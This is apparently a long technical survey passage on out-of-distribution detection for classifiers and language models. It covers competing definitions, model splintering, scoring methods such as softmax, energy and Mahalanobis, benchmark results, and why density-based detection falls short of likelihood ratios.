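A detector meant to catch mistakes should also learn only from training images that the network classifies correctly. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving out the misclassified images before drawing the boxes took almost no extra work and brought a small gain, raising average recall for mistakes from 75% to 77% while average precision stayed at about 68%.

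*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) reports both targets for corrupted images. It measures how well a detector picks out all corrupted images, and separately how well it distinguishes corrupted images the model gets wrong from familiar images the model gets right. The second measure is closer to what Guérin and colleagues want, but it leaves out the cases where an image is novel or the model is wrong, but not both: familiar images the model gets wrong and corrupted images it gets right.

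### Limits of using mistakes as the target

Guérin and colleagues can score a detector by whether it catches the model's mistakes because their images have labels. Their definition assumes that every input has a correct answer Ω*(x)* and that someone can supply it for the test data. When the coffee robot finds a vase, the training data don't determine the correct action, and the owner may never have thought about it. Many requests to a language model have no single correct answer.

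A detector in use can't look up the correct answer, so it must rely on some sign that the model may be wrong, and unfamiliarity is an obvious candidate. Guérin and colleagues accept this. They say that OOD and OMS detection use the same procedures and differ only in how researchers evaluate them.

A model can also be right by luck. The delivery robot that learned to look for doors gives the right answer in all of its training situations, because a customer is always there. Guérin's definition puts all these situations in the robot's scope, even though the presence of a door is a bad reason to hand over a parcel.

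For automatic aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. This rule would discard some predictions that happen to be accurate.

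"Out of model scope" also has more than one meaning. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the term to avoid the ambiguity of "OOD", and uses it for misclassified inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines the scope as the inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate". This definition suits a system that estimates a position, since its output is never exactly right, but it requires someone to decide how large an error is acceptable.

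### What the whole system can tolerate

In robotics, the size of an acceptable error depends on what the robot does next. Sinha and colleagues note that OOD data has no generally accepted definition, and they begin with two ways of thinking about it. The first, distribution shift, concerns populations, so it suits questions about a model's average error when conditions change. The second is *functional uncertainty*, which is about whether a particular model can be trusted on individual inputs. This uncertainty can be high without any shift, because a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set barely covered.

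They then argue that roboticists should look at the competence of the whole system. One of their examples is a delivery drone whose camera software fails to detect an object. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed will probably have no effect, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash. An OOD detector would react to the bird, and an OMS detector would treat the two mistakes equally. A monitor for the whole system should give much more weight to the tree, however ordinary it is.

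It also matters whether errors persist over time. Suppose the drone misses a tree in 5% of frames and crashes after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the tree in any ten given frames would be about one in ten trillion. But a drone that trained on daytime images and flies at night may miss the same tree in every frame. Sinha and colleagues therefore want monitors that can tell occasional errors, which may be tolerable, from consistent ones caused by a change in conditions.

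A robot's own behaviour can also cause a shift. In another of their examples, engineers use data from a slow, cautious drone to predict how other aircraft and people will react to it. If the drone then flies aggressively, aircraft and people react differently and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate. The engineers could reduce this shift by making the drone fly more cautiously where it has little data, which might be easier than detecting the shift afterwards.

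This definition is the closest to what people care about, and the hardest to test. To test it, an engineer needs to know how the planner uses each prediction and what other sensors the robot has, which a folder of labelled images doesn't show. Sinha and colleagues say that common simulators are not very flexible, which often limits researchers to simple changes such as swapping cups for bowls.

### When the categories stop working

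In the cases so far, the designers could describe the situation that went wrong, but sometimes their categories fail too. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this *model splintering*. It happens when someone moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, and an idea that was clear in the old model becomes unclear in the new one.

Gas laws are a simple example. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* lists them alongside the larger changes from Aristotle's physics to Newton's and then to relativity and quantum theory. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, so pressure and temperature are enough to describe a litre of gas. The more accurate van der Waals equation has different constants for different gases, so the description must also specify the gas, such as nitrogen or oxygen. A rule written for "gas" may then need to distinguish between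 them.

Values can splinter in the same way. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia existed, such a person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without having to choose between them. After the country broke up, these loyalties conflicted, and the person's earlier views did not determine which should take priority.

*Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features *F*, a set of environments *E*, and a probability distribution *Q*. The delivery robot's model could have the features "customer present" and "at a front door". Its environments would be the four combinations of these, and *Q* would give all the probability to the two where the features are both true or both false. An empty doorstep has zero probability under *Q*, but the model's features can still describe it.

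Suppose the robot learns to distinguish the person who ordered the parcel from a housemate or a stranger. The old environment "customer at the door" then corresponds to three new ones. The instruction "hand the parcel to the customer" was good enough before, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do if a housemate answers the door.

Splintering is different from being OOD. The airplane is OOD for the cat-dog classifier even though the classifier's categories haven't changed. The delivery robot's instruction splinters because the robot has learned something, which can happen at a doorstep it has visited many times. A detector that compares new inputs with old ones could easily miss this. To detect it, a monitor would also have to compare the robot's categories before and after it learned.

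### What designers know and what the system can represent

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, makes a related distinction in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024). The *possible universe* is everything that could happen, the *known universe* is what the designer knows about, the *modeled universe* is what the system's features can represent, and the task is the part of the world the system needs for its job. In a narrow AI system, the modeled universe is no larger than the task.

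He illustrates this with a system that his group helped build for monitoring freshwater streams. The mix of insect species in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insects, and a classifier learned to tell the groups apart with about 90% accuracy. But there are about 1,200 species of freshwater insects in the United States and about 76,000 worldwide, and stream samples can also contain leaves and trash.

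The designers knew this, but their classifier had no way to represent it. In 2011 a simple detector for new kinds of objects had an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that it rejected a fifth of the familiar specimens when its threshold was set to accept a fifth of the new ones. Dietterich concludes that the classifier was unusable until someone dealt with the problem.

A detector that uses a classifier's own features misses whatever those features don't capture. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings. The classifier finds all the elephant features it has learned, so it confidently reports an elephant and ignores the wings. He argues that such networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty. An ordinary elephant partly hidden behind a tree can cause the opposite mistake, because the missing features make it look new. Across the tests he reports, the AUROC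 of a common score of this kind ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

Novel inputs are usually easier to deal with when the designers knew they could occur. If a classifier wasn't trained on leaves and trash, for example, the designers can collect examples of both and retrain it. Hazards that nobody knew about are worse, partly because engineers optimise their designs for cost and weight. An optimised design often has only a small safety margin against the known hazards, so a small change in conditions can cause a failure that nobody planned for.

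### The training distribution of a language model

A model trained on much of the internet seems to avoid the insect classifier's problem. Dietterich says that with large language models and similar systems, the modeled universe becomes nearly identical to the known one. A model trained without any examples of a Onewheel, an electric skateboard with a single large wheel, should still have the right features to represent it and to separate it from known objects. He adds that what such a model has learned may be unreliable.

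It is much less clear what counts as OOD for such a model, but researchers can define it exactly when the set of training tasks is small. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses simple operations on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. A test is in-distribution if it uses the same sequence of operations as the training data, partly OOD if only some of its operations occurred in training, and fully OOD if none did.

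Nobody can draw up such a list for the internet. Pretraining text contains recipes, court judgments, malicious code and novels about rebellious machines, so almost any topic has some precedent. Yet almost any long conversation is new, because nobody has written the same sentences in the same order before. Whether a conversation is in the pretraining distribution depends on whether one compares topics, styles, facts or exact wording, and the training data don't determine which comparison is right.

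The purpose of the comparison can determine which training data to use. Someone who wants to know whether a model can understand a request should compare the request with the pretraining data, while someone who wants to know whether the model will refuse a dangerous request should compare it with the later safety training, as Feng and colleagues did for MOOD. The second comparison is also more practical because developers know roughly what they put into their safety training.

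### Building detectors without a settled definition

People who build detectors can reply that none of this stopped them from making useful ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score tended to rank digits above noise even though nobody had settled what "out-of-distribution" means. Engineers often work without exact definitions, and a detector that catches most of the trash in a water sample is useful even if nobody can define trash. Guérin and colleagues partly support this reply. They say that most existing OOD detectors can be used to look for mistakes without modification, but they object to how researchers measure success.

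But success is hard to measure without a definition. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined", because earlier researchers wanted to find new classes and some recent ones want to find failures. Researchers with different targets can prefer different detectors based on the same results. Li and colleagues go further and argue that many popular detectors address the wrong question regardless of the test. Theorists also need a definition, for example to work out when a detector can be learned, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) does.

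When a dataset takes the place of a definition, researchers may also start to exploit the dataset, as has happened in work on generalization. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* examines a standard test in which a model answers questions about pictures, and the usual answers differ between training and test. Most published methods relied on knowing how the test was built. Some answered mostly "yes" where the common answer in training had been "no". These methods scored well, but they would be no use against a shift whose form was not known in advance.

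A single definition for every use is probably unnecessary. Farquhar and Gal offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of work covers, and a team with a specific product can often fill it in from experience. The insect researchers knew that leaves would turn up in their samples, so they could collect some and measure how many the detector missed. Developers can't collect examples of a danger that nobody has met yet, so they have to test on something else and hope that it is similar enough.

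## Detection from a classifier's outputs and internal features

Most detectors for image classifiers use numbers that the classifier already computes. The cat-dog network turns a photograph, layer by layer, into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called *features*. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums, one for "cat" and one for "dog", are the *logits*, and the softmax turns them into probabilities. A developer can compute an OOD score from the probabilities, the logits or the features without retraining the network, so these methods need little extra computation and work on networks that someone else trained.

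### Scores from the outputs

If a network has *K* classes and gives an image the logits *z₁*, …, *z_K*, the softmax probability of class *c* is

*p_c* = e^(*z_c*) / Σ_k e^(*z_k*).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's score uses the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*:

*S*_softmax(*x*) = 1 − max_c *p_c*

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives one photograph the logits (8, 1, 0) and another the logits (2, −5, −6), which are each 6 lower. The top probability is about 0.999 in both cases, so both photographs get the same score.

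The *energy score* keeps this information. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020):

*S*_energy(*x*) = −log Σ_k e^(*z_k*)

For the first photograph, the sum is e⁸ + e¹ + e⁰, or about 2,985, and its logarithm is about 8.0. For the second, the sum is about 7.4 and its logarithm about 2.0. The energy scores are −8.0 and −2.0, so the second photograph counts as less like the training data. When one logit is much larger than the rest, as here, the log-sum-exp is almost equal to it, and some detectors use the largest logit instead.

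Familiar images often get higher logits than unfamiliar ones, but this has to be checked by experiment. The usual training objective rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability, and the probabilities stay the same if all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50, a network trained here on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. On three sets of images quite unlike ImageNet's classes, the average FPR@95 (the share of OOD images missed) was 51.5% for softmax and 38.4% for energy. Energy's advantage can disappear on harder images. When Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD, whose images show new classes, softmax missed 77.4% and energy 77.8%.

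### Distances between features

The cat-dog network loses a lot of information when it reduces all its features to two logits. Kimin Lee and colleagues used the features instead in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their method averages the features of the training images in each class and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest class average.

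Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this because some features vary much more than others. Suppose there are two features, both with mean 0, and that their variances are 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean. But the first feature has a standard deviation of 2, so (2, 0) is only one standard deviation away, which is ordinary. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, which is very unusual. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

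√(2²/4) = 1 for (2, 0), and √(2²/0.25) = 4 for (0, 2).

Real features are also correlated, so the general formula uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. If φ(*x*) is the list of features for an image and *μ_c* the average for class *c*, the score is

*S*_Maha(*x*) = min_c (φ(*x*) − *μ_c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − *μ_c*).

This is the squared distance, so the two points would score 1 and 16, but squaring doesn't change which images look more unusual. To estimate Σ, one takes each training image's deviation from its own class average and pools these deviations across all classes.

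Pooling makes sense if the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the features of many networks don't fit these assumptions, which helps explain why the method works well on some networks and badly on others. With one network that classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the method missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a hand-checked set of OOD images. With another network that had 84.5% accuracy, it missed only 31.3%.

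In the first network, the length of the feature vector varied far more than it would if the features formed Gaussian clusters. Images with short feature vectors got low OOD scores whether or not they were in-distribution. Even a plain black image could get a low score, because it barely activated the network. Müller and Hein therefore rescale each feature vector to length one before computing the distances. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, and the best result on NINCO was a miss rate of 18.4%.

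### Comparing networks and practising on outliers

Another approach uses several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained networks on the same data from different random starting points and combined their predictions. To measure how much the networks disagree, one can use entropy, written *H*, which is 0 bits when a prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two classes:

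disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

Suppose two cat-dog networks are given a photograph showing both animals, and each gives 50% to "cat". The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. Now suppose that, for the airplane, one network gives 98% to "cat" and the other gives 98% to "dog". The average is again an even split, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the disagreement is 0.86 bits. The ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous familiar image from a strange one if the networks make different mistakes, but if both give the airplane 98% for "dog", the disagreement is zero again.

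*Outlier exposure* changes the training instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). As *AP-OOD* (2026) explains, it is hard to find training examples that represent the OOD inputs a system will meet in use, so the method substitutes a large and varied collection of other data. The network learns to label familiar images correctly and to be undecided about the outliers. Its training loss is

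*L* = E_familiar[ CE(*f(x)*, *y*) ] + *α* E_outlier[ CE(*f(x′)*, *u*) ],

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for putting too little probability on the target answer. The target is the correct label *y* for a familiar image and an even split *u* for an outlier, and *α* sets how much the outliers count. With two classes, an outlier costs about 0.69 if the network splits its probability evenly and about 1.97 if it gives 98% to one class. After training, the developer uses softmax or another output score as before, hoping that the network will also be undecided about images unlike any of the outliers it practised on.

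### Results on image benchmarks

How well these methods work depends heavily on how similar the OOD images are to the known classes. Researchers call similar ones *near-OOD* and very different ones *far-OOD*. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 scores on EVA02-L, a large network that classifies 91.5% of ImageNet images correctly. These are the results of the best score for each test:

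| OOD images | Share missed (FPR@95) |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, a varied collection | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

A developer would probably do somewhat worse, because they must choose a score without knowing which images the classifier will receive. The ImageNet-OOD result also looks better than it should because EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so the supposedly new classes had been part of its earlier training.

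Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of its classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which had been labelled an electric ray. These pictures had already passed ImageNet's human checks, so they are almost bound to be difficult to detect. With eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, every detection score missed at least 64.4% of them.

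Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written names. They asked a language model to list things easily confused with each ImageNet class, and flagged images that matched those names better than the ImageNet class names. The lowest miss rate was still about 51%. The models could tell the objects apart much better when given the correct names of the 522 unknown classes. The average miss rate across eight models then fell to 13.8%, and the best model missed 6.0%.

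Other recent results are just as uneven. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector that also compares images with text missed 18.2% of the close-up photographs in Textures, a far-OOD set, but 60.9% of the images in NINCO. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies networks trained on a single kind of image, such as clothing. A Mahalanobis detector using features from a separate network that had guided their training missed 1.1% of images from outside the domain but 81.2% of images from new classes within it. The paper calls detecting new classes within the domain "largely unsolved".

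Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect, though. *AOE* (2026) reports that softmax-based detection missed 54.8% of near-OOD images and 58.7% of far-OOD images for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

Improving the classifier doesn't reliably improve the detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipes, using 21 detection scores and eight OOD sets. No score was best throughout. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, then fell slightly. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to techniques such as blending training images, which raise accuracy but make the features of familiar and OOD images overlap more.

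Differences in training may also explain why results for the same method and architecture don't match. Softmax with ResNet-50 missed 43.3% of iNaturalist images in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, but 70.3% in tests by Li and colleagues, who may also have used a different selection of images.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues think that better versions of these scores won't solve the problem. A Mahalanobis score measures whether an input produces unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the network is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. The difference matters because training encourages a classifier to learn features that separate the known classes from each other, but not features that would separate them from everything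 else.

They demonstrated this by training a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then testing it on dogs. A network can tell cats from trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. An output score can't recover the missing information, since the network computes its logits from the same features. In a similar test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

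A network with three classes is an extreme case, and one with 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, has to learn much finer distinctions. To see how much of the problem remains, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet networks and trained an *oracle* for each OOD set. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector can't do. On new images from the harder sets, even the oracle made mistakes, and they call its error, one minus its AUROC, irreducible. This error is only an estimate of the limit, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups. A method that draws a curved one, as the Mahalanobis score does, could in principle do better.

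Most of the detectors did much worse than the oracle, so the features contained useful information that the scores didn't capture. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the combinations of features that worked best for a particular OOD set. But the combinations that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer can't tell which features to keep without knowing what kind of OOD image to expect.

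In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how badly such knowledge transfers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same OOD datasets and on a dataset it had never seen. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of a simple distance-based score that uses no OOD data.

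| Familiar data | Same OOD datasets | Unseen OOD dataset | Score without OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Training on OOD images still helped detection slightly on ImageNet when the test images came from a different dataset, but it harmed detection on CIFAR-100. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. The usual check can't reveal this because it uses new images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang found that the common practice of tuning a single number on a dataset set aside for tuning is safe.

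This result supports the claim that the useful features change from one OOD set to another. It also makes the oracle a less realistic target. Part of the gap between a detector and its oracle comes from the oracle using information about which dataset is in the test, so a better detector couldn't be expected to close that part.

Output scores are also unreliable because networks can be unsure how to label familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and networks are less certain about these. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar images. They were so confident about pictures of striped surfaces that the output scores did about as well as chance.

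Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, softmax had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other output scores, including energy, also averaged over 60%. A random score would miss 95% of OOD images, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would accept the same share of OOD images. The output scores therefore do better than random, but with the usual threshold they still miss most OOD images.

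The results for language were worse. Li and colleagues used a BART language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. On SNLI, where the sentences come from image captions, the output scores missed 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs, which is no better than chance. On QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles, they missed 82.6% to 88.4% according to the paper's table, though the figure in its text is above 92%.

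Missing SNLI examples is weaker evidence of failure than missing QNLI examples. SNLI uses the same three labels as the familiar data, so the model may well answer correctly, and many researchers would then count an alarm as a mistake. QNLI is a different task, asking whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so missing more than 80% of it is a clearer failure. Better results are possible on text. A detector in *AP-OOD*, which pools a model's internal features, had an average FPR@95 of 16.3% on tests with text summarisation, though the difference in task prevents a direct comparison.

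### Attempts to repair the scores

Feature and output scores have different weaknesses, but combining them doesn't consistently improve detection. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on the same scale and added them. The sum did better than either score on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid method, wasn't consistently better either. Combining scores helps only if they fail on different images, and both fail when the classifier computes the same features for a dog as for a cat.

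Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure and averaged the results over three runs of each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets containing new classes, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the natural photographs used as outliers.

The method also reduced accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as blurred or foggy pictures. The training must have changed which class scored highest as well as lowering confidence, because a network that gives "dog" 40% instead of 90% still outputs "dog" if every other class gets less. This is one experiment with a small network, and a different choice of outliers might reduce accuracy less. But a developer should still test accuracy under covariate shift before adopting the method, especially if blurred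 pictures are much more common in use than new classes.

The case against ensembles is more theoretical. Disagreement between networks is meant to reflect *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having limited data. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty can't be the same as being OOD, because it would disappear with unlimited familiar data, while airplanes would still be OOD for a cat-dog classifier. To test this, they put a Bayesian classifier, which uses many possible settings of its weights, on top of fixed features. With more training data, the plausible settings became more alike, and the classifier got worse at detecting OOD images until it was close to an ordinary classifier.

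Their argument works when the data determine the network's weights, which the delivery robot's data don't do. A robot that relies on customers and one that relies on doors would disagree at an empty doorstep however long they trained, so an ensemble containing both would reveal the problem. In practice, though, separately trained networks may all learn the same easy feature, in which case they would agree on the wrong answer, and more data from familiar situations wouldn't fix this either.

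A more direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This remedy suits Dietterich's stream samples better than a self-driving car, whose OOD situations may have little in common.

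Finally, using larger networks and more data helped, but slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues examined, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, was trained on internet-scale data, and its oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Existing scores did worse than the oracle at every network size.

Scale seems to help mainly by exposing a network to more kinds of objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and saw a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD for those trained on ImageNet-21k, though their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' findings, because their networks were all the same size and trained on ImageNet, so a more accurate one had not necessarily learned anything about other objects.

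### What an imperfect score is worth

A Mahalanobis score can help detect dangerous inputs indirectly if they usually have unusual features, just as a thermometer helps doctors detect infections because many cause a fever. Li and colleagues show that this link isn't guaranteed and often fails on existing tests, but they don't show how often it fails for the inputs of a particular system. The dog experiment is worrying because the detector misses the dogs for the same reason that the network mistakes them for cats, so it fails just when it is needed.

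Whether such a score is useful depends on the system's other safeguards. With an FPR@95 of 66.5%, softmax catches about a third of OOD images while rejecting one familiar image in twenty. That could be worthwhile in an app that asks its user to take another photograph, but it would poorly protect a self-driving car that had no other safeguard.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how OOD detection fits into a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a defined set of operating conditions. For example, a car built for Europe may come with evidence that it recognises European traffic signs. That evidence doesn't cover Chinese signs, but a detector can warn that the car has left the conditions for which the argument holds. Safety engineers don't usually rely on a single safeguard,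 and a detector that catches only some of these cases still reduces the risk, provided the safety case doesn't assume that it catches all of them.

The results from larger networks are also somewhat encouraging. On ImageNet-OOD, the energy score missed 77.8% of images with ResNet-50 but 46.9% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2. Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes when using this kind of detector. Miss rates near 17% on NINCO would also have been hard to predict from the dog experiment. The 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k is a reason not to extrapolate too far, since a benchmark can look nearly solved until someone collects harder images. For language models, Feng and colleagues found that adding OOD scores to guard models consistently raised recall, but also that internal features can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training.

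Some reported failures come from mistakes in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on scanned documents. The test counted memos as OOD, but they were in both the network's training data and the familiar examples used to fit the detector, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

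Correcting the tests did not remove the objection. In 19 settings without this mistake, a classifier trained on OOD examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector limited to familiar data closed the gap. Balachandran regards this as the same gap that Li and colleagues found with their oracles. Lee and Kang's results suggest that some of the gap comes from information about the particular test, which no detector in use would have.

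Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input would be under each distribution. Models that estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, a possible alternative to classifiers, provide only one of the two likelihoods needed.

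## Why knowledge of the training data alone is not enough

The natural alternative to a classifier is a model that learns what the training data look like as a whole. Such a model estimates a *density* *p(x)*. If *x* is a single number, the probability of getting a value in a narrow interval around *x* is roughly *p(x)* times the width of the interval, so the density is high where training examples crowd together. A detector can then flag improbable inputs by using the score

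*S*_density(*x*) = −log *p(x)*.

This should catch the airplane that the cat-dog classifier mistakes for a dog. Many *generative models*, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can provide the estimate. But Li and colleagues argue that density models have fundamental limitations of their own.

### When unfamiliar data are more probable

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) starts from a surprising result that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2019. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flagged low-density images would therefore have been more likely to flag the new CIFAR-10 images than the house numbers.

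One might blame a badly trained model, but Zhang and Wischik show that a perfect one can do the same. Suppose the training data are single numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned their density exactly. The logarithm of this density, called the *log-likelihood*, is

log *p(x)* = −½ log 2π − *x*²/2.

Now suppose the new data come from N(0, 0.01), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The average of *x*² is 1 for the familiar data and 0.01 for the new data, so the expected log-likelihoods are

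familiar data: −0.919 − 0.5 ≈ −1.42
new data: −0.919 − 0.005 ≈ −0.92.

The new data have the higher log-likelihood because they all fall near the peak of the density. The density score has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs, the detector flags only values beyond ±1.96. For the new data, ±1.96 is almost 20 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector catches practically none of them.

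Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the result with house-number images. These images have roughly the same average as the CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 data.

Reversing the score would solve the problem in this example, but the detector would then miss any new data far from zero. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a sign of an outlier, but data from another distribution need not be outliers.

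### Comparing two distributions

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let *p*_in be the density of the familiar data, *p*_out the density of the OOD data, and *α* the share of incoming inputs that are OOD. Then

P(OOD | *x*) = *α p*_out(*x*) / [*α p*_out(*x*) + (1 − *α*) *p*_in(*x*)].

Dividing the top and bottom by *α p*_out(*x*) gives

P(OOD | *x*) = 1 / [1 + (1 − *α*) / (*α* LR(*x*))], where LR(*x*) = *p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*).

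LR is the *likelihood ratio*. The earlier ski resort calculation applied this formula, with a ratio of 500 for snowy photographs and an *α* of one in 10,000. The larger the ratio, the more probable it is that the input is OOD. Changing *α* raises or lowers all the probabilities but leaves the inputs in the same order, so a detector can rank them by the ratio without knowing *α*.

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible recall at any given false alarm rate on familiar data, and therefore the highest possible AUROC.

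For example, suppose the familiar data again come from N(0, 1), the new data come from N(2, 1), and the detector may flag 5% of familiar inputs. Density is lowest in the two tails, so the density detector flags everything beyond ±1.96 and catches about 52% of the new data. The likelihood ratio, e^(2*x* − 2), increases with *x*, so a detector based on it flags only the right tail. Its threshold can therefore be 1.64 at the same 5% false-alarm rate, and it catches about 64% of the new data.

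The extra 12 percentage points come from knowing where the new data would be. If the new data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the same ratio detector would catch only about 0.01% of them, while the density detector would still catch 52%. If new data came from the two sides equally often, the ratio would depend only on the distance from zero, so the density detector would be the best possible. A density detector therefore, like the ratio detector, implicitly assumes something about the unfamiliar data.

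In the example with N(0, 0.01), the ratio is highest at zero. At the same 5% false alarm rate, a detector that uses the ratio flags values within about 0.063 of zero and catches 47% of the new data.

### Density depends on how one measures

Another problem with density is that it depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose a factory cuts square panes of glass with sides of 1 to 2 metres, every length being equally likely. The density of the side length *s* is 1 throughout this range, so a density detector gives every pane the same score. If the data record the area *a* = *s*² instead, the density becomes 1/(2*s*), which falls from 0.5 for the smallest panes to 0.25 for the largest. A detector that flags the least dense 5% then flags all panes with sides longer than 1.95 metres, although the panes are the same as before.

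This happens because density is probability per unit of length, area or whatever else one measures. Equal steps in area correspond to smaller and smaller steps in side length as the panes get larger, so each step contains fewer panes. In general, if *y* is a new coordinate for *x*,

*p*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) · |d*x*/d*y*|.

The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the same factor multiplies both *p*_in and *p*_out and cancels.

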